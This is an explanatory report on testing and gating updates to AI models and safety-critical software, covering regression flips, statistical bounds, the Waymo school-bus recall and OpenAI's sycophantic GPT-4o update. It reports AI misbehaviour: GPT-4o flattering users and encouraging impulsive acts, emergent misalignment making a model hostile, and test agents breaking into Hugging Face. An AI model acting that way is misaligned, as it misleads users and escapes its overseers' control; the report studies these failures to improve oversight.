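Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, combined old-against-new comparison with metamorphic testing. Their tool tests classifiers, models that sort text into categories, each time a developer proposes a new version. It makes altered copies of labelled examples by fixed rules, such as changing capitals or adding spaces, a typing error or a negation. It keeps the same set for every version, with a hash of each file, so any difference in results must come from the model.

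Alteron compares the versions only on examples that both classify correctly in their original form, so errors on the original text don't count. For each rule, it calculates the share of altered copies on which each version behaves as it should, and flags a regression if the new version's share is lower by more than a set threshold.

The researchers tested four versions of a small language model, the original and three successive updates. They retrained the original, then distilled it (trained a smaller model to imitate it), and finally quantized the result. This gave 81 comparisons across nine combinations of dataset and rules. Alteron flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release under the tool's settings. All 16 involved spaces, capitals or typing errors. Distillation caused the most, and quantization caused only one.

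The clearest case was a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Retraining raised its accuracy from 46% to 73%. But accuracy alone would not have shown that, among 7,513 examples both versions got right, the share still answered correctly with the extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%.

That case may look worse than it was. The task has three possible answers, so the old version's 46% was not far above guessing. A model that often gives the same answer regardless of the text will also give it when the text contains extra spaces, so that kind of stability has little value. The new version's 45% is still a poor result for anyone whose users make typing mistakes.

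The number of regressions also depends on the threshold. Pass rates also fell in the combinations without any flags, by 4.8 points in one case, so a stricter threshold would have found more regressions. Hossain and colleagues describe the experiment as a pilot, and they did not check whether the flagged changes would have harmed anyone. The method would be harder to apply to a chatbot. A classifier's two answers either match or don't, but two paragraphs can give the same advice in entirely different words.

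### Predicting which answers will break

If a developer could tell which answers an update was likely to break, it could send those requests to the old version or to a person. *No Universal Signal* looks for warning signs that a system could calculate while it is running. The study covers six updates of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The researchers treat the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because the jump was so large.

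The simplest sign is low confidence, meaning that the new model gave its own answer a low probability. Another is likelihood drift, which compares how improbable the two models find the new model's answer, $y$:

$$\Delta = -\frac{1}{T}\log P_{\text{old}}(y) + \frac{1}{T}\log P_{\text{new}}(y),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. A high value means that the old model would have been unlikely to write it.

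No sign worked best everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions, ranking answers by low confidence placed a broken answer as riskier than an intact one 82% to 85% of the time, against 50% by chance. But the researchers calculated this only for questions that the old model had got right, which aren't known when the system is in use. Across all the questions, the figure was 59% to 63%. Low confidence probably also picks out questions that neither model can answer.

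Likelihood drift was more useful for programming, but not reliably so. On HumanEval, it ranked broken answers correctly 76% of the time for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, even without information about which programs the old model had got right. For the other four updates between similar models, it did so 52% to 67% of the time. The old model's confidence barely predicted which programs would fail, so the broken programs were not simply the ones that had been hard for it.

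The researchers then simulated a system that sends the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repairs some negative flips but also undoes some positive ones. Of the three cases they describe in detail, only the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 on HumanEval produced a clear net gain. The system repaired 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three of the 164 problems. The researchers chose the warning sign after seeing the results, and they present the system as a proof of concept.

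A company would also have to keep the old model running and have access to both models' probabilities, so customers of closed services can't use most of these signs. For now, testing important requests before an update is better supported than trying to catch broken answers afterwards.

### Contracts tested by hand

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that customers of hosted models write down their own requirements, which it calls production contracts, and test every update against them. This applies specification testing to a product whose maker publishes no specification. A contract might require that login code passes a security test, or that a data file follows a given format exactly.

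The researchers wrote 25 prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output. They entered the prompts by hand in the web version of seven Claude models and repeated each one three to five times. The login and database functions mostly stayed the same from model to model. Structured output changed much more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped the data in an extra layer, and two models changed the type of error their code raised.

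A person reading these answers might not mind any of the changes, but a program written for the old format would stop working. Such failures are easy to detect, because a short script can check a file's format without judging its content. This is good evidence that customers should test the properties their own software depends on, which a provider's benchmarks are unlikely to cover.

The paper is weaker evidence of how often updates cause problems. It gives no pass rates for its three groups, and some of its comparisons pair a small model with a larger one that was never meant to replace it. The web version doesn't reveal the exact model version or let users control its settings. The researchers chose the prompts by imagining what might go wrong, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has a good measure of how much of a model's behaviour such a set covers.

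Three to five repetitions can also miss a frequent failure. If a model breaks a requirement in 20% of its answers, it has a 51% chance of passing three repetitions in a row and a 33% chance of passing five.

### Variation between runs

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't necessarily remove this variation. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) asked nine models, most of them 50 times, to write the same Python program at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each returned the same file every time, while Mistral Medium returned 50 different files. All the files passed the tests they contained, so the differences in wording didn't matter in practice.

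In another part of the study, the variation did matter. Jacopin gave models a specification in the Rust programming language that included 28 tests, and checked whether they kept the tests in their code. Mistral Medium kept them in all 50 runs, but only 31 of the resulting programs compiled. In another run, with 22 tests, it left them all out. An evaluator who saw only one run could have reported a serious regression or none, depending on the run.

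Some regressions are too large to be due to chance. Claude Haiku 3 kept all the tests in a Python prompt, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. A programmer who upgraded to Haiku 3.5 would have received code without the tests meant to check it.

For less obvious cases, the developer can begin by comparing the old version with itself. If a version answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the chance that it succeeds on one run and fails on the next is

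$$p(1-p).$$

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts in the earlier example are borderline, with $p = 0.5$, and the rest always give the same result. Two runs of the *same* version would then show about 12 negative flips. If comparing the old and new versions showed 25, perhaps half of them would be due to chance rather than the update. Running each prompt several times and comparing success rates makes it easier to tell which prompts the new version handles worse, but takes proportionally more computation.

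### When the tests and graders change

A test set gradually loses its value even if nobody changes it, because right answers go out of date. *RADE* mentions an assistant that has to know a supplier's returns policy, which changes often. If the test set still contains last year's policy, an update that learns the new one will show up as a negative flip.

Test questions can also end up in the next version's training data. The new model may then have memorised the answers, and its positive flips would show only that it had seen the questions before. Keeping the questions private helps, though a customer who tests a hosted model has to send them to the provider. Metamorphic tests, which change details such as names and numbers, offer a partial check. A model that answers the published wording correctly but fails the changed version has probably memorised the answer.

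Even a private test set becomes less reliable if engineers fix each failure it reveals and then use it again to judge the result. After enough rounds, the model does well on those items but has not improved on similar ones. *RADE* recommends testing each update on two sets, a permanent one that shows what has changed since earlier versions and a fresh one that reflects what users are asking now.

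The grader can introduce errors. Jacopin reports that his script for scoring the models' code showed 88% of the tests passing, while Python's own testing tool gave the correct figure of 100%. If he had scored the old version with Python's tool and the new one with his script, he would have found a 12-point regression that didn't exist.

Developers often use another language model to grade free-form answers, and that model receives updates too. Suppose the developer in the earlier example graded the old version's answers in March and the new version's in June, and the provider updated the grading model in between. If the updated grader rejects 3% of the answers it would have accepted before, it would reject 27 of the old version's 900 right answers, which is more than the 25 negative flips the developer is trying to explain.

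The remedy is to store the old version's answers and grade them again alongside the new ones, using the same grader and instructions. The developer should also have people grade a sample, particularly of the flips, because a grader can make the same mistake consistently. If it scores flattering answers too highly, for example, an update that flatters users more will look like an improvement.

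## How much testing and field experience can establish

Even with a reliable grader and a fresh test set, a developer must decide how many tests to run. The number needed grows quickly as ε, the tolerated failure rate, falls. For the most serious harms, nobody can run enough tests before release, so developers also rely on how earlier versions performed and how the update behaves once customers use it.

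### The rule of three

Suppose a new version fails on each trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. An evaluator who has seen no failures can reject every value of $p$ that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

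For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1% (3 divided by 3,000). The 95% describes the test, which a version with a failure rate above 0.1% would pass less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the tested version has a 95% chance of having a failure rate that low, because that chance also depends on how likely such a low rate was before testing.

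One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$. With 3,000 trials, these bounds are 0.16% and 0.21%. A developer who repairs the fault behind one failure and then reports the other 2,999 trials as a clean run overstates the evidence, because those trials tested a different version.

Test sets often contain fewer independent trials than they appear to. If a developer rewords each question $m$ times, and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the set is worth roughly

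$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. For 300 questions in ten wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 545, and a clean run bounds the failure rate at 0.55% instead of 0.1%.

### The cost of detecting a doubling

Finding out whether an update has made failures more common takes many more trials than bounding the failure rate. Suppose the old version fails at rate $p_1$ and the new one at $p_2$. The developer wants a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when the versions are equally good, and wants to notice a real increase 80% of the time (the test's power). With different prompts for each version, the number of trials per version is

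$$n = \frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

The formula gives about 1,830 trials per version to detect a doubling of the failure rate from 1% to 2%, and about 185,000 to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000. When failures are rare, detecting a doubling takes roughly $18.5/p_1$ trials per version, where $p_1$ is the failure rate before the doubling, so each tenfold fall in that rate requires ten times as many trials.

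| Failure rate | Trials without a failure needed to bound it | Trials per version needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,830 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 18,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 185,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 18.5 million |

Smaller increases cost more still. To notice a rise from 1% to 1.5%, the developer needs about 6,100 trials per version.

Developers can reduce the number of trials they need. Paired tests, in which both versions answer the same prompts, need fewer trials when the versions tend to fail on the same ones. If years of use have established the old version's failure rate, the developer only has to test the new one, and about 1,000 trials are enough to detect a doubling from 1%. But the old rate has to come from the same kind of use, so a thermostat's failure rate over a mild autumn is a poor baseline for an update released in January.

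A popular chatbot handles 185,000 requests very quickly, so for common products the main difficulty is finding people who can tell which answers were failures. For a pacemaker or a car, it is hard to get enough trials in the first place.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli applied this reasoning to software on which lives depend. Critical aircraft systems are often required to average less than one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years.

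Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to find and fix faults, plot how the time between failures grows, and extend the curve. But reaching failure rates this low requires extending the curve far beyond the data.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote among their outputs. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together once in ten billion hours. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written programs in the 1980s and found that they failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict, partly because some problems are hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli concluded that proving independence to the necessary precision would take as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save. Aircraft software may well be that reliable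 even if tests can't prove it, but confidence in it has to come mostly from how engineers design and review it.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same kind of calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so

$$n = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death would be needed to show that a car's software is at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the software's actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

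Fleets have grown since then. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation of Alphabet's robotaxi company, puts Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace, Waymo would drive 275 million miles in a little over two and a half years. But software companies rarely leave a version unchanged for that long. Waymo had one release in wide use for about two months in the autumn of 2025, during which it drove perhaps 17 million miles. Even if nobody had died, those miles alone would have shown only that the release's death rate was at most about 16 times the human rate.

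Less serious harms are much easier to measure because they happen more often. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate of reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles. If a self-driving fleet drove 3.9 million miles without an injury, which is the distance Waymo's fleet covers in two weeks, that would be enough evidence that it matches the human rate.

### How much of the old record carries over

A company could reach 275 million miles sooner if it could count those driven by earlier versions. The strictest approach counts none of them. In 1993, the software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described this as the conservative way to treat a repaired program, which is to regard it as new and count only its failure-free running since the last change. This approach never overstates the evidence from earlier versions, because a single wrong character can break a program that has run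 well for years. But a fleet updated every two weeks would always be starting again, and its operator would learn almost nothing about rare harms from a decade of driving.

Engineers are usually less strict and keep the evidence for any part the change cannot have affected. They list the altered parts, trace every part that uses their outputs or shares memory, processor time or power with them, and retest all of these. If version 1.0.1 of ENISA's thermostat only redraws the display, and the display runs on its own chip, years of reliable heating remain good evidence. If the display and the heating control share a battery, the engineers have to check how much power the new drawing code uses.

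This method depends on tracing every connection, because a part can misbehave after an update even though nobody has edited it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes such a case, involving a feature that kept Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while children could still be crossing. The feature had not caused this problem in earlier releases. Relying on that record because the feature's code hadn't changed would have been a mistake, though a careful engineer would have seen that the feature depended on the predictions and retested it.

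Engineers can rule out very few effects of retraining a neural network, because training can adjust all of the weights and every answer depends on most of them. There is no separate block of weights for medical questions that an engineer could show was unaffected by training on new examples of computer code. In the emergent misalignment experiments, training GPT-4o on insecure code made it hostile in unrelated conversations, which is direct evidence of how far such effects can spread. Freezing most of the weights and training only a small addition does not help much if the addition influences every answer.

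Some evidence still holds after retraining. A separate program that limits a robot arm's speed still works whatever speed the new network outputs, provided the limit doesn't rely on the network's own judgement. Evidence for a safety filter outside the model is less certain to hold, since the new model may phrase harmful answers in ways that are new to the filter.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

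An evaluator can take a middle course between counting everything and counting nothing by putting a figure on their trust in the new version before testing it, then adjusting that figure using the test results. Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues have developed this approach, which they call conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and few evaluators could justify one. The conservative method needs only one or two statements and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

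Suppose the evaluator believes with probability $\theta$ that the new version's failure rate is at most $a$, and wants to show that it is at most $b$, a somewhat higher rate. In the least favourable case, a good version has a rate of exactly $a$, and a bad one has a rate barely above $b$, where tests are least likely to expose it. After $n$ trials without a failure, the probability that the version meets the target is at least

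$$\frac{\theta(1-a)^n}{\theta(1-a)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

Take $a$ as 1 in 10,000 and $b$ as 1 in 1,000. The same 3,000 clean trials then support very different conclusions:

| Belief in the new version before testing (θ) | Probability after 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 62% |

An evaluator who starts at 90% reaches about 96% after only 1,000 trials. Evidence from the old version can therefore save a lot of testing, but only if it justifies the starting belief. For a small repair to well-understood firmware, an engineer could use the change analysis and the old version's record to defend a high value of θ. For a retrained network, the engineer would have to rely mainly on how often the same team's earlier retrainings had gone wrong.

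Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao showed in 2020 that when a new version is supposed to be better than the old one, using what people know about the old version as the starting belief about the new one can be too optimistic. This can happen even if the new version is certain to be at least as good.

Suppose the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to fail on 10% of trials. The update leaves a perfect version perfect and reduces a 10% failure rate to 0.1%. The new version then passes all of its 100 trials. An evaluator who still assumed that the version was either perfect or failed 10% of the time would put the chance of failure on the next trial at about 1 in 380,000, because a version with a 10% failure rate would almost never pass 100 trials. The correct chance is about 1 in 2,100, because the update made the fault so rare that a faulty version would pass 100 trials about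 nine times out of ten.

Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini have applied similar mathematics to cautious deployment, in which a company starts with a little driving, so that few people are at risk, and each period without an accident helps justify a somewhat longer one. They find this approach largely sound as long as conditions stay the same. An update or a move to a new city breaks that assumption unless the company can argue that the change did not make the cars more dangerous.

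### What a larger sample misses

All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a share $w$ of real situations never appears in the test. Without other evidence, the evaluator has to allow for failure in all of them, so after $n$ clean trials the bound becomes

$$p \le (1-w)\,\frac{3}{n} + w.$$

If tests omit 1% of the situations that occur in use, 3,000 trials without a failure put an upper bound of 1.1% on the failure rate, and three million would only reduce it to about 1%. Beyond a certain point, looking for missing situations is therefore far more useful than repeating familiar ones.

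Many short trials are misleading when a fault takes time to appear. If three thousand thermostats had each run Nest's faulty firmware for a day, they would have accumulated more than eight years of combined operation without revealing the fault, which took two weeks to appear.

Some faults can also require a combination of conditions, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Thirty conditions that are each either present or absent form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. A test set can include every condition many times and still omit the combination that causes a fault. A system can also behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind then add only false confidence.

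### Waymo's school bus fix

Waymo's repair of its school bus fault shows how hard it is to judge an update from field reports. The company's recall report dates the first known event to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded away. Waymo found that event through its own monitoring, and nobody had issued a citation. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common and traced the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. After what the report calls successful validation, Waymo rolled it out in steps between 5 and 17 November. A formal recall of 3,067 vehicles followed on 10 December.

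The Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, soon objected that the fix had failed. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), the district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after a letter of 5 November in which, according to the district, Waymo said that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a student was still in the road.

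Those five cases are weak evidence about the fix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, three days before the rollout finished, so some or all of the five cars may have had the old software. The district was right to complain that the reassurance came too early, but no one can tell whether the new release was at fault without knowing which software version each car had.

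Later cases are harder to dismiss. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24. So five probably occurred in the eight weeks after the rollout ended.

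Five cases show that Waymo's cars still passed stopped buses, but are too few to establish whether the cars did so less often. Allowing for holidays, those eight weeks contained at most about six weeks of school. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, the district would have expected nine. Even if the fix had no effect, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing five or fewer. If Waymo's cars met more buses in December than in October, the improvement could have been larger than it looks.

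The missing figure is how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a Waymo statement about safely navigating "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. Waymo also said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That may be true. Human drivers illegally pass the Austin district's buses a little over 7,000 times a year, but they also meet those buses far more often than Waymo's cars do. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, which software version each car was running when it passed one, and what part remote staff had played.

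Police and school officials instead compared repeat citations. FOX 7 Austin reports that about 98% of people who receive a citation for passing a bus don't receive another, while Waymo kept receiving them. The comparison is unfair in one way, because it compares a single person with a whole fleet. But every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so a fault that an update doesn't fix can recur wherever Waymo operates.

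In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo tested two cars there for four hours, and that "another two or three violations" followed. Even if the cars had made 100 perfect stops that day, the rule of three would have shown only that their failure rate was below about 3%, with 95% confidence. A car park also lacks the traffic of a real street.

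The 12 January case shows what such a test could miss. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. In that account, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

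Waymo had described its fix as a change to how the car weighed staying still against getting out of the way. That change may have worked as intended on 12 January, since the car did stop. The failure came from cautious software combined with a human's wrong answer to its question. The November update could therefore have passed every test of the fault it was meant to repair and still left children exposed to this one. Waymo's recall report links only 12 citations to the repaired behaviour, although the district had counted 19 violations by then, which suggests that the violations had more than one cause.

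A year later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was on every car, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing, notes that NHTSA keeps the total count confidential and has not found that the fix failed.

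Most incidents came after the fix, but that doesn't show the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the rollout ended, and the following year contained perhaps 35 weeks of school. If the fix had halved the weekly rate, about two thirds of all incidents would still have come afterwards. Waymo's seven months without a citation are more encouraging, though they include the summer holidays. A citation also requires a camera or a witness, and the first event in Waymo's own chronology did not lead to one.

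In June 2026, after Waymo recalled its software over freeway construction zones, the automated vehicle safety specialist Phil Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the repeated failures called the company's validation of quick fixes into question. He also asked whether faults had become harder to repair because of a move to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained network does most of the work previously split among separate modules. That would fit the problem of carrying evidence over to a retrained network, but Koopman only posed it as a question. The school bus fault doesn't settle it, because Waymo could name the feature that had misfired and the change that had triggered it.

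The freeway repair supports his criticism of the validation. Waymo (2026) began updating its cars on 16 June and resumed freeway driving nine days later. By mid-November, California had barred the company's cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country and filed a new recall over closed lanes, for which it was still developing a remedy. Waymo's cars drive two million miles a week, but only part of that is on freeways and very little is in construction zones, so nine days of driving could not have shown that the June update worked.

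### Tesla's Autopilot remedy

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA had reviewed 956 reported crashes and found 467 that fitted the patterns it was concerned about. Tesla sent the cars an over-the-air update that added more prominent warnings and further checks on whether the driver was paying attention.

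On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed that investigation and opened a recall query into the remedy, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests of them. In a letter to Tesla the following month, it reported 20 such crashes. It had announced no conclusion by late 2025.

As with the school buses, a count of 20 crashes can't show whether the update helped. The remedy was a success if the old software would have had 40 crashes over the same distance, but it made matters worse if the old software would have had ten. To find out which, investigators need to know how far people drove with Autopilot on similar roads before and after the update. NHTSA's own tests can reveal a gap in the remedy without the wait for more crashes. One trial is enough if a tester in an updated car can look away from the road for a long time without getting a warning.

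Autopilot is harder to evaluate than a driverless car because its safety depends on how drivers respond to it. A warning that works at first may later annoy drivers, and some will find ways around it. Tesla also told NHTSA that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Two cars with the same software could therefore offer different protection, which a fleet-wide average crash rate would not show.

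## How release gates decide whether an update ships

Waymo's safety committee decided on 30 October 2025 to release the company's school bus fix. Somebody has to make a similar decision about every update, and the point at which they make it is called a release gate. The update goes no further unless it meets stated conditions.

### The parts of a gate

A gate has four parts:

- the evidence that engineers must produce, such as test results or a colleague's review;
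- the threshold that the evidence has to meet;
- the people who may override the result;
- the changes that have to pass through the gate.

The last two are easy to neglect. A company may test new model weights for weeks but let one engineer edit the system prompt in an afternoon.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for the most severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the advisory group can't stop a release by itself. A committee of the board oversees the decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI systems, finds similar provisions in other developers' policies, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations and some form of oversight.

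A company can also use several gates in sequence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by employees and public release) and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. The earlier reviews are needed because a model can do damage before its release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an even earlier gate, which would require developers to document their safety measures before continuing to train their most advanced models.

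### Blocking and tracked measures

A blocking measure stops the release if the result misses its threshold. With a tracked measure, developers record the result and may discuss it, but no result automatically stops the release. If $f_k$ is the new version's failure rate on blocking measure $k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ is the limit for that measure, the update can ship only if

$$f_k \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every blocking measure } k.$$

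Tracked measures don't appear in this rule, so a terrible score on one of them is compatible with a release.

In early 2025, the evaluations that could block an OpenAI launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, such as requests for help with an attack. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company used its tests of hallucination (confidently stating false things) and deception more to track overall progress than to block a launch. A model that misled honest users could have done badly on those tests without OpenAI being obliged to hold it back.

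Making every measure a blocking one can also stop good updates from shipping. Suppose a gate has 20 independent blocking tests, and each wrongly fails a good update 5% of the time. A good update then has a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of failing at least one. Engineers who see most of their good updates blocked will soon look for ways around the gate. Developers can avoid this by keeping the list of blocking measures short, or by making each test large enough that false alarms are rare.

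### A gate for a code-writing assistant

*Test Before You Deploy* outlines a release gate for a company that uses a hosted model to write its server-side code. The company sorts its test prompts into risk categories and gives each category its own threshold. The table adds invented results for 1,000 answers from a new version of the model.

| Risk category | Test | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
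| Code that works with a database | Run the code against unit tests | More than 95% pass, including some mandatory tests | 384 of 400 pass, including the mandatory ones |
| Structured data files | Check the format | 100% comply | 299 of 300 comply |
| Security | Run a standard security audit | No violations | No violations in 300 |

Of the 1,000 answers, 983 pass, or 98.3%. A gate with a single overall threshold of 95% would let the update through, but separate thresholds block it because of the one malformed file. The company could then reword its prompts, change the workflow around the model or fall back on the old version, and it would have to repeat the tests before trying again.

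The number of tests affects the outcome as much as the thresholds do. The database code passed 96% of 400 tasks, but its true pass rate could plausibly be as low as 94%. A company that wanted 95% confidence that the true rate exceeds 95% would need about 388 passes. The 300 security answers contained no violations, but by the rule of three, this only shows with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%.

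A zero-failure threshold is also easier to meet with fewer tests. An assistant that makes a security mistake in one in every 1,000 files has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests but only a 37% chance of passing 1,000. The gate therefore has to set the number of tests in advance, or an engineer can get an update through by running fewer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that flattered users passed a release gate that used several kinds of evidence, and OpenAI has described in unusual detail how that happened. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each, its engineers typically developed many small adjustments, tested them independently, combined them into one candidate and evaluated the candidate for launch.

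After initial training on large amounts of text, a candidate model went through two more training steps. It first learned from examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it wrote answers to prompts, several reward signals scored them, and training made the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measured qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer.

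The April candidate included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This sycophancy included flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

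A small example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and three changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.12 (the figures are invented). With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 0.18. With all three, its lead is

$$0.30 - 3 \times 0.12 = -0.06,$$

and training begins to reinforce flattery. Only a test of the combined candidate could reveal this.

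OpenAI did test the combined candidate, in four main ways:

| Review step | What it found | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good | No test used for launch decisions measured sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | They seemed to like it | The measures showed what pleased users, which wasn't always good for them |
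| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off | They didn't name sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style |
| Safety evaluations | OpenAI reports no failure | The blocking ones mostly concerned malicious users |

The A/B test was less independent of the training than it appeared. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had been trained with a reward signal based on the same kind of rating. If that signal taught the model to please people, the update was bound to do well on a test that counted how many people it pleased. A short test is also poor at measuring harm that develops slowly. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

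OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work was part of the launch process yet. The company therefore had to choose between good metrics and some testers' vague unease. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

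The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake in the episode was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the people who had used the model. He is right about this case, but the rule is harder to apply generally, because experienced testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out well, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often that happens. A workable compromise is to let a tester's doubt delay a release until somebody has written a specific test for it. In April 2025, that would have meant asking the testers what felt off and then writing a few hundred prompts in which a user is plainly wrong and wants to hear otherwise.

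### The reversal and the promises

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see from early use that the model was behaving badly. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and some of them had the sycophantic model for four or five days.

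The company then promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement;
- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
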